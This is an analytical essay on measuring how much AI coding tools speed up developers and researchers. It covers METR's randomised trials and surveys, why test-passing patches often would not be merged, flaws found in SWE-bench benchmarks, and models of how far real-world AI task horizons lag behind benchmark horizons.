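Most earlier experiments had found that AI saves time. Borg (2025) measured a median reduction in time of 30.7% in an experiment run in late 2024. Those experiments typically used self-contained exercises, such as writing a very basic web server, which give AI an advantage over someone new to the problem. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes results from controlled experiments as mostly positive, with a few finding no significant difference. Such studies are hard to compare because they measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach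 (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, and found that a single study typically uses five.

### The follow-up and why METR doesn't trust it

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 codebases, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that the data had become unreliable.

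| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

METR reports "a speedup of -18%" for returning developers. The minus sign means that tasks took less time, though it is easy to misread the figure as a slowdown. METR confirmed this in a progress report the same month, writing that newer models seem to cause "material acceleration". Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objects to posts that overstate the result as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

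The intervals for both later estimates include zero. The intervals for the original group and the returning developers overlap only between +2% and +9%, which suggests that something changed, but the returning group includes only 10 of the original 16 developers.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that would bar them from using it on half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined told METR they were not submitting some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

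Leaving a small number of tasks out of a trial can hide much of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has 100 two-hour tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on 80 of them and 75% on the other 20. This reduces the total time by 19%. If the developer keeps those 20 tasks out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of only 5%.

This reasoning depends on developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do. But developers who misjudge the average effect could still know where AI helps most. METR also notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the error.

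Task times also became harder to measure, because developers who used agents often worked on something else while an agent was running and found it difficult to say how long either job had taken. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

### Surveys and transcripts

METR has tried cheaper methods that don't require anyone to give up AI, and they produce much larger estimates of the speedup, partly because "how much faster" can mean several things. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time each code change takes, and the engineer starts writing eight of them a day.

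The old day's work would now take six hours, a gain of 33%, and the new day's work would once have taken 12 hours, a gain of 50%. The gain in value is between the two, because the engineer chose to make the extra code changes only once they took less time. If AI makes code changes five times faster and each originally took five hours, the gains are 67% for the old work, 200% for the new work, and 124% in value by METR's formula.

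The trials are probably closer to the lower figure, since developers proposed tasks without knowing whether they would be able to use AI. Some still chose tasks with AI in mind.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times faster with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much AI increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of those questions, respondents recalled an increase of 1.3 times for March 2025 and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

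In March 2025, the developers in METR's first trial were taking longer with AI while believing it made them faster. The survey's respondents were different people, but they could have made the same mistake. The trial's developers thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were really 0.84 times as fast, an overstatement by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents exaggerated by the same factor, their threefold speedup would really be about twofold. Nobody has measured whether people have become better judges of their own speed since then.

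There are hints that survey respondents still exaggerate their gains. METR's staff, who know about the earlier mistake, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could check the public results of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the value. The sample was also hardly representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

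Such surveys matter to forecasters because AI companies use them too. The LessWrong user wunan pointed out that Anthropic's heaviest AI users reported a median twofold speedup in late 2025.

In a separate analysis, METR (2026) used records of 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR technical staff in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. METR compared that estimate with the time each person spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x.

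METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit. The language model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates they were checked against, and were usually too high. The records also leave out everything people did without Claude Code. Someone who is four times faster for half the day and no faster for the rest gets only 2.5 times as much done. Much of the work might also never have been done without AI. In a sample of eight code changes by one employee, the changes that person wouldn't have made otherwise accounted for about 47% of the estimated human time.

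The analysis suggests that the trials could underestimate AI if running several agents at once increases savings. The person with the highest savings ran more than two main agents at once on average, while most colleagues ran little more than one. Developers in the 2025 trial mostly worked on one task at a time. But the extra agents may have done less important jobs, and with seven people it is hard to tell.

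### Comparing models with each other

The newest trial avoids the recruitment problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

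This trial is the closest of METR's to AI research, and in it a better model helped people do a research engineering task much faster. But it was a pilot with a single task, and the goal, making a script faster, is unusually easy to check. The trial also doesn't show how fast participants would have been without AI, so Fable 5's total speedup depends on what we assume about Opus 4.6. Fable 5 made participants about 2.2 times as fast as they would have been without AI if Opus 4.6 made them 1.2 times as fast, but only 1.5 times as fast if Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.84 times their speed without AI.

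Gains on a fixed task may not carry over to a whole job. In June 2026 a US government order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and many developers went back to an older model. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), the Harvard researcher Yining Hua found that the amount of work these developers completed barely changed. The study wasn't randomised, and the outage was short.

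### How much one slowdown should change a forecast

A slowdown in early 2025 fits both the constant-lag model and the persistent-gap model, because the tools were still weak.

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much such a result should matter:

$$\frac{P(\text{gap persists}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{gap closes}\mid\text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{gap persists})}{P(\text{gap closes})} \times \frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{gap persists})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{gap closes})}$$

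Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking the gap is equally likely to persist or to close later. The forecaster gives an early trial an 80% chance of finding a slowdown if the gap will persist and a 70% chance if it will close. If the trial finds a slowdown, the odds that the gap will persist become 8 to 7, so the probability rises from 50% to only 53%.

Suppose researchers repeat the trial each year with the newest tools. If the gap is closing, slowdowns should soon become rare. The percentages here are invented, and each trial's result is independent of the others once we know which model is true.

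| Trial | Chance of a slowdown if the gap closes | Chance of a slowdown if it persists | Probability it persists after slowdowns every year | Probability it persists after one slowdown, then speedups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 70% | 80% | 53% | 53% |
| Year 2 | 20% | 60% | 77% | 36% |
| Year 3 | 5% | 50% | 97% | 23% |

Three slowdowns in a row would almost settle whether the gap between benchmark results and developers' actual gains persists. Speedups would be less decisive, because developers could still gain something if the gap persisted, just less than the benchmarks suggest. Researchers would have to measure how large the gains are and how fast they grow to distinguish further between the competing explanations.

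Missing tasks make a slowdown weaker evidence that the gap persists. Suppose developers withhold so many tasks that three-eighths of the trials that should show a speedup show a slowdown instead. In year 2, the chance of a slowdown rises to 50% if the gap closes and 75% if it persists. A slowdown is then only 1.5 times as likely if the gap persists as if it closes, instead of three times. A speedup is still half as likely if the gap persists, as before.

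METR believes its follow-up study underestimates the speedup from AI tools. If so, the apparent speedups are still mild evidence that the gap is closing, though a second slowdown would have been hard to interpret. Because the confidence intervals include zero, the results justify only a small change to a forecast.

### Are AI researchers like open-source maintainers?

In some respects, the developers METR studied resemble the engineers who maintain an AI company's training software. Both groups are highly skilled and know their own code well, and the engineers look after a large system in which mistakes are expensive. The reasons METR found for the slowdown could easily apply to them too.

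The maintainers in METR's trial had to satisfy reviewers with strict rules about style, tests and documentation, and 75% of the maintainers read every line the AI wrote. Much research code, by contrast, only has to last for one experiment. Becker and colleagues note that their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects and in unfamiliar code.

AI companies also have early access to their own models, and their staff are used to running several agents. That should make them faster than the developers METR studied, at least at coding. But even for maintainers, METR's trials left out other parts of the job, such as design discussions and reviewing colleagues' work.

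Work other than coding can become the bottleneck in ordinary companies too. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the gains didn't fully carry over to the firms' software output. With agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Research teams that can skip most reviews would lose less of the gain this way.

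The 2025 slowdown is therefore weak evidence that AI research won't speed up. It is stronger evidence that forecasters shouldn't convert benchmark scores directly into speedups or accept developers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them. The problem with developers' estimates matters most for forecasts based on coding uplift, which rely partly on staff surveys.

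## Why code that passes tests may still be unusable

In METR's 2025 trial, developers worked more slowly with AI, even though the best models at the time could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI had selected from SWE-bench. This may be partly because the benchmark's standard is lower than the developers'. The benchmark only requires a patch to pass the tests, whereas the maintainers who decide whether to merge it into the project also have to work with the code afterwards.

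The tests don't show whether other people can understand the code, whether it follows the project's conventions, or whether the model wrote documentation and new tests to catch future mistakes. They also miss faults in any behaviour they don't cover. A model might fix a bug in one function, leave the same bug in a similar function, and pass because the tests call only the first.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that works correctly but still isn't good enough. The task was to write one function for printing warnings in a C++ project and use it everywhere. When a warning was several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text, but if a developer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will end up there.

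### METR's first comparison

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with human review on 18 tasks from two projects in its developer trial. Maintainers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting any emoji. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the human author's tests.

The model passed the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR had estimated that it would succeed at about half of one-hour tasks in the time-horizon tests, so these tasks don't seem to have been unusually hard. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, four of which had passed, and found none that a project could merge as it stood. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests, three had documentation problems, three broke formatting or similar rules, and one didn't do its main job correctly.

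METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix a patch that had passed the tests, and 42 minutes to fix the average patch. Doing the work from scratch took 1.3 hours, so fixing the average patch would save almost half the time, which is hard to reconcile with the slowdown in the trial. But METR considers the estimates very rough, and they leave out the time developers spend writing prompts and waiting. The reviewers also weren't the projects' own maintainers.

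### What maintainers would merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) improved on this design. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

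The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch, although they could have recognised some of the human ones. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a rejection doesn't always mean a patch is bad. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

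After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower when maintainers graded the patches. The result was similar when METR counted any patch that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable as a pass.

The human control group has only 47 patches, so its true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. A raw rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 62% at the low end of that range and 42% at the high end. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage by giving them a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. However, METR favored the models by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the most common fault in its earlier study.

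The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches also failed to fix the problem properly. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often still, but maintainers rejected many of the additional patches for poor code quality, so its merge rate barely rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

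### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair problems, and had three engineers check each candidate. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting progress.

For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task didn't, such as a function name that the description never gave. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but its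 tests came from a patch that fixed three.

These flaws affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to the highest score possible without guessing the hidden requirements.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning drew on a later version of the software that has the option. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All three could reproduce a human-written fix or the exact wording of a problem, so their training data had included at least some of the material. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

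This seems to conflict with METR's study, which assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. METR checked a small, non-random sample of such patches and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem in 27. Both findings could be right if many patches that fail unfair tests fix the bug but have other faults that maintainers would object to. METR may still have underestimated the merge rate. If models had correctly solved every flawed problem and maintainers had accepted half of those patches, the rate would rise by about eight percentage points, which would explain a third of the gap.

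OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an audit found about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed some of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

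### Grading for mergeability

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode in June 2026 to test whether a maintainer would merge a model's code. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the original 150 tasks and their marking criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task.

Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer wouldn't merge a patch that fails them. Others cover readability and style. The grading program runs the maintainers' tests and checks whether the patch changes files it shouldn't. It also runs the tests the model wrote on the original, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the bug. A language model judges qualities such as readability. Another model adapts the maintainers' tests when a valid solution uses different names, which addresses one of the problems OpenAI found.

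Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks, 55% more projects, and more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing every instance of a bug when the prompt mentions only one. At release, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

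Fable 5.2's 49.1% is an average score, not the share of its patches that maintainers would merge. A patch with any blocking fault scores zero, and the others get partial or full credit depending on how many criteria they meet. The share of patches without a blocking fault is therefore at least 49.1%, and probably higher.

FrontierCode's standard may also be stricter than the one real maintainers apply. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, often because Cognition's checks found subtle faults in the original. Cognition doesn't give a score for ordinary human patches, so the models can't be compared with a human baseline like METR's 68%.

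### Do merge rates rise with test scores?

If maintainers always accepted the same fraction of passing patches, forecasters could keep using test scores with a single correction. METR found some evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but that evidence depends heavily on which results one includes. A positive number in the last column means test scores rose faster than merge rates.

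| Results included | Test score minus merge rate, in points | Difference in yearly gain, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn project only | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx project only | 23.3 | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest project only | 43.1 | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap is large in every row, but in the first three rows the difference in growth is less than twice its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

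METR also converted the results into 50% time horizons.

| Model, in order of release | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR calculated that the tests overstated Sonnet 4.5's time horizon about sevenfold and GPT-5's around twentyfold. These horizons aren't comparable with METR's main series, because SWE-bench contains few long tasks and its human completion times are only approximate. METR considers the growth rates too uncertain to use.

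A sevenfold gap changes a forecast only moderately if it stays constant. Suppose the horizon measured by tests starts at 50 minutes and the horizon measured by maintainers starts at eight minutes. If both double every four months, the second reaches a working month of 167 hours about 11 months after the first. If the second doubles every six months instead, it reaches that length 31 months after the first.

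FrontierCode will eventually provide a better trend, but it doesn't yet, because Cognition has released three versions since June and Fable 5.2's gain of 3.6 points over Opus 5.5 is a single comparison. FrontierCode's results do show that models with similar scores can differ widely when graded more strictly. Opus 5.5 and the open model Kimi K3 were about 10 points apart on version 1.1 and 28 points apart on the stricter version 2.0. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 were similarly close on METR's automatic tests but much further apart when its maintainers judged their code. A forecaster who applies the same correction to every model will therefore overrate some of them.

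The right correction also depends on what the code is for. A script for one experiment doesn't have to meet a mature project's standards for style and documentation, but it still has to give correct results. A bug that changes an experiment's result without causing an error may be worse than one that crashes the program. A forecast of AI research should therefore give less weight to rejections for style than to rejections for code that doesn't work.

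### How much a second attempt could repair

METR suspects that better prompts and feedback would fix many of the faults its maintainers found, but neither of its studies tested this. Many of the faults look easy to repair. For example, a model can write missing documentation if someone points out the omission. But a patch isn't mergeable until all its faults are fixed, and each of the 15 patches in METR's first study had at least three.

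Giving a model the project's rules in advance isn't enough to make its code usable. FrontierCode's prompts include each project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, but the best model in June 2026 still scored only 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. However, Lu and colleagues chose those tasks to be difficult, and the models got no feedback on a first draft.

Feedback also takes reviewers' time. Suppose a maintainer reviews 100 AI patches that passed the tests and accepts 50. The model revises the other 50, and the maintainer accepts half of those. The project has now merged 75 patches instead of 50, but the maintainer has done 150 reviews instead of 100, so each merged patch still takes two reviews on average. Revision would save human time only if the model corrected its own faults before anyone looked, or if another AI reviewed the first draft reliably.

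Merge rates for first drafts therefore understate what AI can produce with help, but merge rates after several rounds of revision don't account for the work that help requires. METR suggests a study that accounts for both by comparing how long AI agents and humans take to reach a finished patch, including review and revision.

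## Whether real-world usefulness trails by a fixed delay or falls further behind

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on how their researchers use AI agents at work. Ramez Naam calculated from this data that the agents reliably complete tasks of about ten minutes, far shorter than their benchmark results suggest. A gap that size delays the dates in a forecast by a year or two if it stays constant, and by much more if it keeps growing.

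### The two models

Let *h*(*t*) be the benchmark horizon at time *t*, doubling every *d* months. Let *r*(*t*) be the real horizon, the length of ordinary work task that AI completes with the same probability. Under the constant-lag model, today's real horizon equals the benchmark horizon of *L* months ago:

$$r(t) = h(t-L)$$

Since *h* doubles every *d* months, going back *L* months divides it by $2^{L/d}$. The ratio of the two horizons, *g*, is therefore constant, and it gives the delay:

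$$g = \frac{h(t)}{r(t)} = 2^{L/d}, \qquad L = d\,\log_2 g$$

Under exponential growth, a fixed ratio corresponds to a fixed delay. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months. A 133-fold gap is four times as large but adds only two doublings, for a delay of about 25 months.

The delay also depends on the doubling time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts METR's doubling time at about 135 days in 2025 and about 210 days over the longer run.

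| Gap | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | At 135 days | At 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33-fold | 18 months | 22 months | 35 months |
| 133-fold | 25 months | 31 months | 49 months |

Under the persistent-gap model, the delay itself grows. One way this can happen is that real horizons double more slowly, every *d′* months:

$$g(t) = g_0\,2^{\,t\,(1/d\,-\,1/d')}$$

If horizons on real work double every 7.2 months while benchmark horizons double every 3.6, a 33-fold gap between them grows to about 105-fold in a year. Real work would then be 24 months behind the benchmark, up from 18. With real horizons doubling that slowly, AI would take 36 months to do at work what it can do on benchmarks today, compared with 18 months if the lag stayed constant.

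Usefulness could also fall further behind if there is a ceiling on the kinds of task AI can do. Suppose AI follows the benchmark with a fixed delay on three-quarters of research tasks and always fails the rest, perhaps because they require judgement that nobody knows how to train. Its overall success rate can never exceed 75%, so it never has an 80% horizon. Its 50% horizon still doubles on schedule, because a 50% overall success rate requires success on only two-thirds of the tasks within its reach, so the 50% horizon would not reveal the ceiling.

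A large gap is compatible with both models. To tell them apart, forecasters need at least two measurements of real work, some months apart.

### What OpenAI and Google reported

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier reads the records of researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimates how long a person would have needed for each task, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. This probably makes agents look better than they are, because the outcome of open-ended work is often harder to judge.

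OpenAI published a second report in November, subtitled "The jagged frontier", with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Serving code has to be fast and work with the rest of a large system, so it may resemble the mature codebases where METR's developers got little help from AI.

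These figures seem to conflict with OpenAI's announcement in September that it had built an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, and its agents needed a lot of it. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so counting only unassisted successes leaves them out.

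In its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components of the work with humans still involved. This finding covers the whole research process, so it doesn't by itself show how long a task Google's agents can handle. Naam's estimate of an 80% horizon provides that information.

### Naam's comparison

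Naam compares the companies' real horizons with benchmark horizons at 80% success, which he estimates by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into hours on METR's scale. His model-matched comparison uses the ECI scores of the models behind the workplace data. His frontier comparison uses the best model available on 1 September 2026, which has an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours.

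| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Real 80% horizon implied by Naam's figures | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Model-matched gap | 33-fold | 41-fold |
| Frontier gap | 133-fold | 177-fold |
| Gap to the horizon in *AI 2027* | 111-fold | 114-fold |

The model-matched gap is the right measure of how much ability a model loses between benchmarks and real work. The frontier gap also includes the difference between the best model and the models in the workplace data, which is about fourfold (two doublings) and unrelated to how messy real work is. The last row tests an old forecast. If *AI 2027* predicted horizons that were too long, that is an error in the forecast, not evidence that benchmark results overstate usefulness.

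The frontier figure also looks high. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025, and doubling every 3.6 months from there gives about five hours by September 2026. METR's revised test raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. If its 80% horizon rose by the same percentage, the trend would reach just under eight hours, and the gap would be about 40-fold instead of 133-fold.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. This is his most important claim, since a constant 33-fold gap would still fit most fast forecasts if they were delayed by a year and a half. But it also has the least data behind it, covering only four months at one company.

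### The gap at 50% success

The choice of an 80% success rate makes a big difference. Marcus calls 50% "a low bar" in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Even 80% is probably too low for unattended work on an expensive training run, but 50% is plenty for a script that a researcher can check in a minute.

OpenAI's two bands are enough for a rough estimate at both levels. Suppose a typical task in each band is at the band's geometric midpoint, 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer. Suppose also that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, as in METR's curve.

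| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds after each doubling of length | 50% of what they were | 63% of what they were | |
| Real 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Real 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 16 minutes for October is reasonably close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's figures.

No published benchmark figure at 50% matches Naam's, but the 5.5-fold ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons, from the METR results that tdo quoted, gives a rough conversion. Applying that ratio to Naam's benchmark horizons gives these gaps for OpenAI:

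| Comparison | Benchmark horizon | Real horizon | Gap | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, model-matched | 6.6 hours | 12 minutes | 33-fold | 18 months |
| 80%, frontier | 26.7 hours | 12 minutes | 133-fold | 25 months |
| 50%, model-matched | 36 hours | 2.2 hours | 16-fold | 15 months |
| 50%, frontier | 146 hours | 2.2 hours | 66-fold | 22 months |

The model-matched gap at 50% success is about half the gap at 80%, because success rates fall more gradually with task length at OpenAI than on METR's tests. Agents at OpenAI fail more of the short tasks but do relatively well on the long ones.

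Another way to find the delay, without using the ECI, is to look up when models had the same horizon on benchmarks. A real 50% horizon of 2.2 hours in October 2026 almost equals GPT-5's benchmark horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes from August 2025, 14 months earlier. The real horizon of 51 minutes in March 2026 is slightly below the benchmark horizon of roughly one hour that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached in early 2025, about 13 months earlier. So at 50% success, the delay barely changed between March and October, as the constant-lag model predicts.

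At an 80% success rate, the same method supports Naam's view. The real horizon was close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's benchmark horizon of 15 minutes in both March and October. The delay therefore grew from about 13 months to about 20 over the seven months between the two measurements.

The 80% result is much less reliable, though, because it requires extending a line from tasks of several hours down to tasks of about a quarter of an hour. Worse performance on long tasks can also raise the estimated 80% horizon, a problem METR warned about in its own 80% horizons. If OpenAI's agents had succeeded on 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the line would be steeper and the estimate would be 36 minutes instead of 16. Part of the apparent stagnation at 80% comes from agents improving faster on long tasks than on shorter ones. OpenAI's success rates on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would be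 better evidence than any fitted line.

### Three objections

Naam's post takes up three objections to his comparison.

The ECI might be the wrong measure. It covers much besides coding, and converting it to hours adds more error. The choice of index can also change how fast a model seems to have improved. In a discussion on his blog, Todd wrote that Claude Mythos looked like about six months of progress in 2.2 months on Anthropic's version of the index, but outsiders thought it was on trend on Epoch's version. A reader replied that both comparisons used Anthropic's data and that Naam had only converted it to Epoch's scale.

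An error in the conversion would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. If the ECI rises 15 points a year while horizons double every 3.6 months, each doubling corresponds to 4.5 points. A 33-fold gap then corresponds to about 23 points, more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR's direct measurements also put the 50% horizon of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week, close to the 36 hours in the table. The ECI objection is a good reason to doubt the exact ratios, and a stronger reason to doubt small changes in them over four months.

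Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best agents can do. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from general instructions while a person oversees it. This standard is looser than finishing without intervention, and Claude supplied some of the ratings, so the figure can't be converted into a horizon.

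Better models at Anthropic could explain why the frontier gap is larger than the model-matched gap, but not the model-matched gap itself, which compares OpenAI's models on benchmarks with OpenAI's models at work. To close a 33-fold gap, Anthropic would need some other advantage worth about five doublings, such as better tools or staff who are better at using agents.

The third objection is that some real-world tasks are impossible. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody can complete, but researchers often assign them without knowing it. An agent may lack permission to open a file, or the researcher may have asked it to reproduce an effect that was never real. A person would fail too, so these failures are weak evidence about the agent's ability.

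Suppose 20% of the tasks in both of OpenAI's October bands were impossible. Excluding them would raise the success rates to about 58% and 44%. The estimated 50% horizon would rise from 2.2 hours to 4.1 hours, and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44 minutes. A similar correction would reduce Naam's model-matched gap from 33-fold to about 12-fold. This objection is the most serious of the three, but a 12-fold gap still corresponds to a delay of 13 months.

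If the share of impossible tasks stays constant and below 20%, they shorten the 80% horizon by a fixed factor without changing its growth rate. At 20% or more, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon, which a forecaster could easily mistake for a limit on AI.

Errors in the human times could also make the real gap smaller or larger than Naam's. METR's times come from newcomers to a project. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an experienced colleague would take, its two-hour tasks might be six-hour tasks on METR's scale, and the real gap would be smaller. But METR found that its own language model usually overestimated human times, and if OpenAI's classifier does the same, the gap would be larger.

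### When researchers change what they delegate

METR gives every model the same tasks until it revises the test. OpenAI's researchers choose new tasks every day, and their choices depend on what they think the agents can do. For this reason, OpenAI cautioned that its figures don't isolate changes in capability. The Rundown AI notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain some of the improvement.

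The effect could be large. If researchers asked agents only for inference and serving code, with a 25% success rate, and then switched 39% of their requests to monitoring training runs, with a 79% success rate, the average would rise to 46%. That is nearly the whole increase OpenAI measured on two-to-four-hour tasks, without any improvement in the agents. The example is extreme, but OpenAI found that the use of agents for monitoring grew notably between January and August. Comparing tasks of the same length doesn't remove this effect, because tasks in the same time band can differ in difficulty.

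Average success rates can also hide progress if researchers delegate harder tasks as agents improve. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones, and researchers delegate equal numbers of each, for an average of 40%. If the agents improve to 70% and 30%, and researchers then trust them with more hard work until it makes up three-quarters of the tasks, the average is still 40%. OpenAI reported a shift of this kind too, towards higher-level tasks that take longer.

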